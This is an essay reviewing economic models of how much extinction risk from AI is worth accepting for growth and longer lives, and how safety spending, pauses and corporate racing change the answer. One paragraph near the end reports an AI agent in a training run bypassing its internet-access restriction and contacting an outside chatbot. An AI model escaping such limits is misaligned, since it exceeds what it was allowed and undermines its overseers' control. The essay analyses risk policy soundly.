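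3. People should stop when the cost has caught up with the gain. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side, u(c)/(u′(c)c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. So people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

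This rule doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate, because a larger population or a lower discount rate increases the value of the growth and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

### Why a year of life is worth about six years of consumption

Economists infer the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

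For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, the usual American figure of $10 million comes to $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. (The 4.5 years in the previous section come from Jones's 2025 paper, which uses a higher figure for consumption.)

A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because people value the first few thousand dollars of consumption, which buy food and shelter, far more than the last few thousand. Measuring a year's consumption as $40,000 treats every dollar as if it were worth only as much as the last one.

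Now suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Using it for another year adds 10% of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing a year of life, which is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they value a year of life more. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss is also 10%, and people should stop using the AI.

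If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% from the start and people should never use the AI. The cutoff is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

### How curvature changes the answer

With a 1% risk, the remaining question is how rich people must become before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. This depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, Jones's utility functions are:

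- for γ = 1, u(c) = 6 + log c, so a year of life is worth 6 + log c years of consumption
- for γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption

He chose the constants 6 and 7 to make a year of life worth six years of consumption today, when c = 1.

At γ = 1, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold (e⁴ ≈ 55). At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. At γ = 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

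| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The paper's best-known result is that the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but doing so raises expected welfare by only 12%. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, and a 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would achieve 78% of that improvement with an 18% chance of extinction. Someone who accepts γ = 1 but is at all unsure about the risk therefore has good reason to stop much earlier than year 40.

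The result for a 2% risk is also sensitive to the assumed value of life. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, the planner no longer rejects the AI outright. At γ = 1, the planner uses it for five years, which carries a 10% chance of extinction.

The effect of faster growth depends on γ. If the AI brought 30% growth with the same 1% risk, the best period of use would double from 40 to 80 years at γ = 1, but increase only from 4.5 to 5 years at γ = 2.

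Jones's first model has no growth without the AI, so people who switch it off stay at the same income forever. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, lets the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% risk, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. The AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth people could have had without it. In another of his cases, the planner stops using the AI altogether. Houlden's change to the model makes much less difference when growth from the AI is very fast.

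### Why infinite wealth may be worth little

At γ = 2, an average American today has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption would raise their utility to 6.5, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 6.9. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds 0.7, so utility has no upper limit.

Jones's second model uses this ceiling to ask about more extreme growth. The AI now carries a one-time risk of killing everyone as soon as people start to use it. If they survive, they keep it forever. The model gives a risk cutoff, δ*, the highest one-time risk at which using the AI is still worthwhile:

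δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so people live 100 years on average. Deaths and impatience, less an allowance for births, make future utility count for 2% less each year. At γ = 2, the sums are simple:

1. If everyone had the maximum utility of 7 forever, total welfare would be 7/0.02 = 350.
2. People fall short of the maximum by 1/c. With 2% growth this shortfall shrinks by 2% a year, and it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. Welfare without AI is therefore 325.
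3. With 10% growth, the shortfall adds up to only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, and welfare is 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.
4. With a singularity that makes consumption infinite at once, there is no shortfall. Welfare is 350 and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

Ordinary growth would already give people 93% of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of wealth can justify an extinction risk above 7%. Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth would be just as good as a singularity.

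Adding longer lives changes the cutoffs far more than adding infinite wealth. The last two columns of this table show what happens if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. (Jones doesn't report γ = 1.5, so that row applies his formula to it.)

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
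| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At γ = 1 or below, the cutoff for an immediate singularity is 100%, so a planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty for a chance of infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner also report that most estimates of people's own risk aversion are above 1.

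Those estimates come from ordinary decisions, not decisions about extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that their model, like Jones's, uses the same number for how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They know of no good reason why the two should match, and describe the question as unexplored.

The ceiling is also questionable. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products improve what money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, so the ceiling was probably lower then, and AI might raise it again. If a singularity raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 16%. The claim that infinite wealth is worth little therefore depends on AI mostly giving people more of what they already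 have rather than new products.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The ceiling on utility limits the benefit of extra consumption within a year of life, but not the benefit of extra years. Markus' Academy describes the difference as trading lives against lives instead of lives against consumption.

In the example with γ = 2, halving the death rate lowers the rate at which future utility shrinks from 2% to 1.5% a year. The maximum welfare is then 7/0.015 = 467. Subtracting a shortfall of 9 leaves 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. Almost all of this comes from longer lives, since the cutoff would still be 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

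For people who think γ is 2 or more, then, the case for taking a large risk is mainly medical. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median risk of 10%, which is twice the cutoff for growth alone and about a third of the cutoff with longer lives. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the survey also covers outcomes that some people survive and the cutoff assumes that the AI delivers what it promises.)

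Jones argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely also find ways to reduce deaths. This seems likely, but halving the death rate would be hard. Average lifespans would double to 200 years, so AI would have to slow ageing as well as cure particular diseases. The model also assumes that the death rate halves at once, although new drugs need years of trials. A delay matters less than one might expect. If growth sped up immediately but the death rate halved only after 30 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 29% to 20%.

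A more serious problem is that the model has only two options. If a weaker AI with little risk of killing everyone could find most of the same treatments, people could live longer without taking the larger risk. The main added benefit of the dangerous AI would then be faster growth, and the cutoff would be back near 5%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical argument much further. He counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy whenever:

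(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so not developing AI isn't safe either.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, an assumption Bostrom's later models drop. Discounting future years by 3% a year would lower the limit to about 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value additional years less the more they already have.

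The calculation leaves out everything people care about besides their own lifespan. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that people alive today also care about their children and the world continuing. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are not the whole of ethics, and that he wanted to examine one part of a more complex view. On that understanding, his argument gives a strong reason not to delay a safe AI, but no one should accept the 97% risk.

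### Discounting and future generations

Bostrom leaves future generations out, while Jones's second model includes everyone who would be born. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight in this model lowers the highest extinction risk worth accepting for a singularity. That maximum falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because people would be risking an endless future to get a limited benefit sooner.

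When Jones lowers his discount rate for births and impatience by 1.45 percentage points, the extinction-risk cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for a singularity alone. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff instead rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% comes more from population growth than from longer lives. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a death rate half a percentage point lower makes the population grow half a point faster every year. After 500 years there would be about 12 times as many people as otherwise. If the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the welfare of those extra people outweighs everything else in the calculation.

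Jones tries to answer this objection with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles everyone's lifespan. The population doubles once and then stays constant, and the cutoff is 50%. Houlden describes a variant in which people discount their own future years by 1%, which lowers the cutoff to 25%. So longer lives can justify a large risk without endless population growth, though the risk must be much lower than 91%.

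All these results assume that a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Growiec and Prettner discuss an alternative in which a planner cares only about the average wellbeing of the people alive at each date. In Jones's model, such a planner would see no benefit in longer lives, because a year at age 150 is exactly as good as one at age 30, so living longer doesn't change the average. Most people would find that conclusion wrong too, since they want to live longer themselves. Views that count whole lives, such as Houlden's variant, avoid this conclusion.

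Counting people in full also leads to results that hardly anyone would accept. Houlden shows that in the first model, population growth caused by AI cancels out extinction risk. If the AI makes the population grow by 1.1% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk, the planner should never switch it off, even though humanity would almost certainly die out in the end. He also mentions a well-known puzzle in which a coin flip either kills everyone or slightly more than doubles total welfare. A planner who maximises expected welfare should accept the flip every time, but after ten flips the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in a thousand.

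### What death and extinction count for

Jones gives death a utility of zero, but only the gap between the utility of being alive and that of being dead affects the result, and he sets that gap using the value of a statistical life. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, the 4.9% cutoff would fall to 2.6%, and if it were worth 3, the cutoff would rise to 8.7%. Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoff of 0.28% comes largely from a far wider gap, as the previous section explained.

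However, the gap comes from risks that individuals take with their own lives. A worker who accepts higher pay for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death expects family, friends and everyone else to go on living. Extinction would also end every project and tradition that people hope will outlast them. If a society considered extinction twice as great a loss as in Jones's model, the cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% if deaths were also halved.

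In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would not see the two as equally bad, and says that this could lead to more cautious cutoffs.

Even someone who only adds up lives has a good reason to treat the deaths of 800 million people differently from a 10% chance of extinction. In Jones's model, a population that loses a tenth of its members stays permanently a tenth smaller than it would have been. But real populations have often recovered from wars and epidemics. If the survivors had more children and filled the gap within a century, the 800 million deaths would reduce the number of future lives by far less than a tenth, while a 10% chance of extinction would still reduce the expected number by a tenth.

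Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary explanation for why people may instinctively accept too much extinction risk. Our ancestors could take some risks with their own lives because their children and relatives could carry on without them. But if something kills everyone at once, no relatives are left to carry on. If people judge extinction by the instincts they developed for personal danger, studies of dangerous jobs will understate how much humanity should pay to avoid it.

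### Who would choose, and for whom

The planner in these models chooses for a single average person. But the value of a year of life rises with income, so people with the same utility function can disagree sharply about how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth if their incomes differ.

If γ is 2, growth is 10% a year and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, the stopping point is 1.57 times average American consumption, or about $63,000 a year. Someone who already consumes $80,000 would reject the AI, while someone who consumes $20,000 would want to use it for 11 years, until their consumption reached $63,000, at a total extinction risk of 11%.

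This fits Jones's suggestion that poorer countries might tolerate more risk, but his formula can't be used to estimate how much more. At γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year. In the least developed countries, where Jones puts living standards at about a fiftieth of the American level, average consumption would be around $800. The formula implies that someone living on that amount would be better off dead, which is plainly false. The direction of the effect is plausible, but Jones built the model around American incomes, and it is unreliable at much lower ones.

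Poor people would also need to receive some of the growth. Someone with flat wages and no capital would face the same 1% yearly chance of death and gain nothing.

The risk people would accept also depends on their age. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch. For example, if a successful AI added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 67% (1 − 10/30), while a person with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25% (1 − 60/80). Parents might apply their children's lower limit instead of their own.

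In ordinary safety policy, people can often avoid a risk or ask for more pay to accept it. Nobody could opt out of extinction, and if a gamble on AI caused it, nobody would be left to compensate the victims. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails because a surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas whoever launches a dangerous AI puts eight billion people at risk, including those who refused. That lack of consent remains an objection however large the total expected gain.

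In practice, Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to be made by political leaders or the heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Safety techniques might then fail to reduce the overall risk, because they could lead someone who would otherwise have held back to launch an AI.

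Jones also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. He suggests that it could be best to wait while the risk is still falling, and to apply a cutoff like his only once the risk can't be lowered any further. Newer models, such as the one in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, focus on how fast to proceed and on the large uncertainty about how much safety research reduces the risk.

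## Paying to reduce the risk, and delaying the technology

A society that doesn't want to accept the risk from AI as it stands could pay to make AI safer, or delay it. Jones studied the first option in 2025, starting from a short calculation:

1. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.
2. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than the economy produces in a year.
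3. If people face the risk over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones rounds this to 5%.

Only people alive today count in this sum. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophes such as nuclear war and pandemics. They think democratic governments can't rely on arguments about the far future, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people now.

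Jones compares his figure with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity, in a pandemic with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If AI is at least that dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. But Covid killed 1.3 million Americans despite the precautions, so the 0.3% is closer to the risk that remained than to the risk the precautions were meant to remove. No one chose the 4% by weighing costs against benefits, either. In an earlier paper, Jones and two co-authors estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

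The $100,000 is also an upper limit, because it is the value of removing the whole risk. How much a society should spend depends on how much of the risk the spending would remove.

### Jones's spending model

Jones's main case rests on four assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points.
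- The danger arrives once, after ten years.

The remaining risk is then:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining extinction risk |
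|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

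Spending is highest when it is moderately effective. If money achieves little, it is better spent elsewhere, and if it achieves a lot, less is enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in one third, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said society should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

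These results conflict with the short calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but removing the entire 1% risk is worth only $100,000. Removing a third of a percentage point, as in the main case, is worth about $33,000.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, so one unit of consumption is ten years' worth. A life worth 180 years of consumption should therefore be entered as 18 units, but Jones enters it as 180 before adjusting for age. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. Jones's slides from July 2025 use the same equations.

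With the units corrected, the best choice in the main case is to spend nothing. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, cost more than the reduction is worth. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 10% the best share is 15.8% of GDP, the figure Jones reports for a 1% risk. The case for enormous spending therefore still holds at a risk of 10%, the AI researchers' median estimate, but at 1% it depends on safety spending being more effective than Jones assumes.

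### How far money lowers the risk

Nobody has good evidence on how effective safety spending is. In his March 2025 paper, Jones gives a simpler formula in which spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. His July slides use 0.1% but also make the risk a tenth as large, so the result stays the same. In the main case of the full model, the figure is about 0.28%. The largest of these values is almost 30 times the smallest, and none of them comes from data. The slides list the effectiveness of spending as an open question.

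It is easier to work out how effective the spending would have to be. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by 3 in 10 million, and spending $310 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 11,000, or 0.009 percentage points.

On Jones's assumptions, $310 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.0035 points. In his formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth, but the first money spent on a neglected problem can usually pay for the cheapest and most useful measures. A few billion dollars would therefore be easy to justify even with weak evidence that the spending reduces the risk, while hundreds of billions would require much better evidence.

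Some spending could increase the danger. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. For instance, research that makes a system more obedient could also make it more useful, leading companies to deploy it sooner.

In slides discussing Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York says that the costs of precautions were well defined during the pandemic, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so he doubts that economists can treat safety spending and AI development as separate choices.

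Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", although his slides list current spending as another open question. The forum post's title claims that the right amount is more than a thousand times current spending. If the right amount is $310 billion a year, that would put current spending below $310 million. For comparison, Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change.

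How much people *should* pay may also differ from how much they are willing to pay. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on finding and deflecting them, and guesses that this halved the risk. If so, the risk to an American over ten years fell by about 1.2 in 100,000, equivalent to saving roughly 4,000 lives. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model for a risk ten years away.

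Chevalier's estimate includes smaller asteroids that would destroy only a city. Leaving these out raises the figure to about $1.2 million per life, which is still very low. Few Americans oppose the spending; in a 2023 survey, only 9% thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The risk from AI would be even harder to judge, because nobody can calculate it the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path.

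### Waiting to learn about the danger

Delaying the technology means giving up growth instead of spending money, and its main benefit is time to learn about the risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even if it became clear that they harm learning.

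In their numerical example, the probability that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Each year without one is good news. By their equations, the probability falls to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when:

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value of all later losses

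Sectors where the technology could do little damage should adopt it first. Adoption is slow in the early years and speeds up as people become confident that the technology is safe. If damages range from one to five times a sector's output and half of the adopters can't switch back, full adoption should take about 40 years when the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8% a year.

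The surprising conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly has two causes. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and they discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year counts as much as 71 years of today's losses (1/(0.04 − 0.026)). If it grows by 3.8% a year, it counts as much as 500 years (1/(0.04 − 0.038)).

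The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a discount rate that is barely higher than the growth rate. The equations break down if the technology improves by more than 4% a year, so they can't be used for explosive growth. The result also reverses if the damage in a sector would be less than what the technology produces there, because faster improvement is then a reason to adopt it sooner.

The economist Joshua Gans has a different objection, which Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises. He argues that some effects of AI, such as whether it replaces workers, are hard to assess until firms use it, so slower adoption also means slower learning. His argument is strong when people can withdraw the technology or repair the harm, and much weaker when they can't. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast however many sectors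 adopt the technology, but they accept that trying it in a few sectors first might be useful.

Gans (2024) also warns that uncertainty about regulation can discourage innovation. He cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

Neither side's version of learning works well for extinction risk. Nobody can learn from deploying an AI that kills everyone, and slow adoption across sectors gives little protection if a single company's system could cause extinction. The delay would have to come before the company builds or runs the system, and people would have to learn from tests in which the system can do no serious harm.

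### When faster growth makes people safer

Delay is also risky if the world is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses don't go away when technology stops advancing. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology:

total risk ≈ sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

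This total can exceed 100% because it adds up yearly risks, but a lower total always means a better chance of survival. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction before safer technology arrives. If the stage lasts 40 years, the chance of extinction is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance is under 10%. If progress stops during this stage, the chance rises to 39% over a century and eventually approaches certainty.

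Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. As in Jones's models, people value life more as they get richer, so they spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in some countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes people rich enough to buy that safety sooner. Merely expecting a richer future also leads people to spend more on safety today, because they have more to lose.

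The argument can fail in several ways:

- **Developing a technology may itself be the danger.** If ten experiments each carry a 1% risk of extinction, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take ten years or five. Faster progress doesn't help, and never running the experiments would be safest.
- **Haste may add risk.** If running two of those experiments a year made the yearly risk 4% instead of 2%, the total over five years would be 18%.
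- **Safety may not keep up.** If technology speeds up but safety measures improve on their own schedule, faster growth can turn a good chance of survival into none.
- **Governments may fail to act.** The Kuznets curve depends on someone using the extra wealth to reduce the risk.

In the newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, treats this as an argument against slowing down, and claims that risk is "outrun". But it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth can be too fast when haste adds risk, so the danger of zero growth doesn't show that the fastest possible growth is safe.

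A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument may fail if AI brings a very high peak in risk. In the simplest model, the argument still holds because faster progress also shortens the time spent at the peak. But the peak would come sooner, so people alive today would be more likely to face it. The commenter would prefer to spend a larger share of income on safety without changing the speed of growth, an approach that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also supports.

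Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument concerns technology as a whole. They note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that makes viruses easier to engineer may well be safer than speeding up or slowing down everything. A pause in developing the most capable AI systems would likewise let most other research continue. It could still prolong existing dangers if AI would have helped to reduce them, for instance by designing vaccines, but it would be far from the permanent stagnation that they show to be fatal.

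### What a pause would have to achieve

Houlden uses Jones's first model to estimate the effect of a six-month pause. He supposes that AI will raise growth to 30% a year and carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that the pause lowers this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In his other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the gain in safety.

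With higher curvature, people would use the AI for only about five years, so a slightly lower yearly risk does little for them. However, the largest gain from the pause in his examples is 3.3% of the value of the future, while typical losses are around 0.4%, so someone who is unsure about the curvature could reasonably favour the pause.

These estimates leave out the lives that AI might save. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in Jones's second model, a year's delay would mean about 40 million more deaths worldwide, or 0.5% of the population. If only the number of deaths matters, a one-year pause would have to lower the extinction risk by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile. A pause that companies used for safety research might achieve this if the risk is 10%, but probably not if it is 1%, because it would have to eliminate half of the risk.

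### Why competitors take more risk than a planner would

A planner would count all the harm that an AI might do, but a company has reason to count only its own share. Suppose launching a system carries a 1% risk of extinction, and the company has 10,000 owners and employees. At $10 million per life, the risk costs them $1 billion, so they gain from the launch if it earns them more than that. The same risk costs Americans as a whole $34 trillion.

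Acemoglu and Lensman show how such a gap speeds up adoption. In one of their examples, the damage firms could cause is measured in multiples of output, and firms bear only the square root of that number. The table applies their equations to a sector where the damage would be three times output, so firms would bear about 1.7 times output.

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Best year to adopt | Year firms adopt |
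|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 35 | 27 |
| 3.8% | 48 | 33 |

Firms can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax equal to the harm that firms ignore would solve both problems, but the government would need to know the size of that harm in every sector. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait.

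Jones told Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will build advanced AI anyway, and that it may build it more safely than they would.

Suppose two companies each believe that their own system would carry a 4% risk of extinction and their rival's 5%, and that whoever finishes first will dominate. Each concludes that it makes the world safer by racing. But if both took two more years, the risk might be 1% whoever won. Neither company can get this result by slowing down alone, because its rival would then win with the riskier system.

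Countries have the same problem. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government that counted only American lives would ignore 96% of the deaths it could prevent. Chevalier expects some countries to let others pay for safety research, much as the United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence. If the United States instead restricted AI, other countries might develop it faster, especially poorer ones that need growth more.

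Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. The tax would also make racing to develop AI more expensive. Jones suggests international agreements too, like those on nuclear weapons, though the spread of AI may be harder to limit.

### The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

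Competition explains why Amodei asks for coordination. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February his company, Anthropic, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jones's prisoner's dilemma describes the same reasoning, which may be correct for a single company.

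Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Companies have good reasons to fix problems that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. These reasons are much weaker for extinction, because a company can't lose more than everything it has, and the people harmed couldn't sue.

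President Trump objects to slowing down at all, as the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The best economic case for his position is that a slowdown delays medical and other benefits, and that rivals abroad might not join it. The delay in benefits is a reason to keep a pause short and use it well. The chance that rivals won't join is a serious objection to a purely American slowdown, but it is also an argument for an agreement with China.

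OpenAI has paused some of its work after an AI agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn only from a disaster or its absence, but incidents like this one can reveal a danger before it does serious harm.

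OpenAI says it will resume training once it is confident in its additional safeguards. Tying the pause to evidence rather than a fixed date makes sense if the purpose of waiting is to learn. But OpenAI will judge that evidence itself, and other people would bear almost all of the harm if it judged wrongly. Outside evaluators could correct this only if they had the power to prolong a pause.

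## What interest rates and asset prices say about both claims

Some economists look at long-term bonds to find out what investors believe about AI, because investors who lend money for 30 years can lose a great deal if their forecasts are wrong, while people who answer surveys lose nothing. These economists use the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns on top of inflation. The yield, or yearly return, on US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) shows this rate directly because the payments on these bonds rise with inflation.

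### Why a boom and a catastrophe would both raise interest rates

Suppose someone can lend $100 today and get it back with interest in a year. They want interest for three reasons:

1. They are impatient and value next year's consumption a little less than this year's (ρ).
2. They may be dead by then, in which case the money is useless to them (δ).
3. They expect to be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less. If their consumption grows at rate g, the dollar loses about γ × g of its value to them, where γ is the curvature of utility.

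The real interest rate has to make up for all three:

r = ρ + δ + γg

If it were lower, people would rather spend or borrow than save, and borrowers would have to offer more interest. The table uses an assumed impatience rate of 1%.

| Yearly growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
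| 10% | 1% | 12% | 22% |

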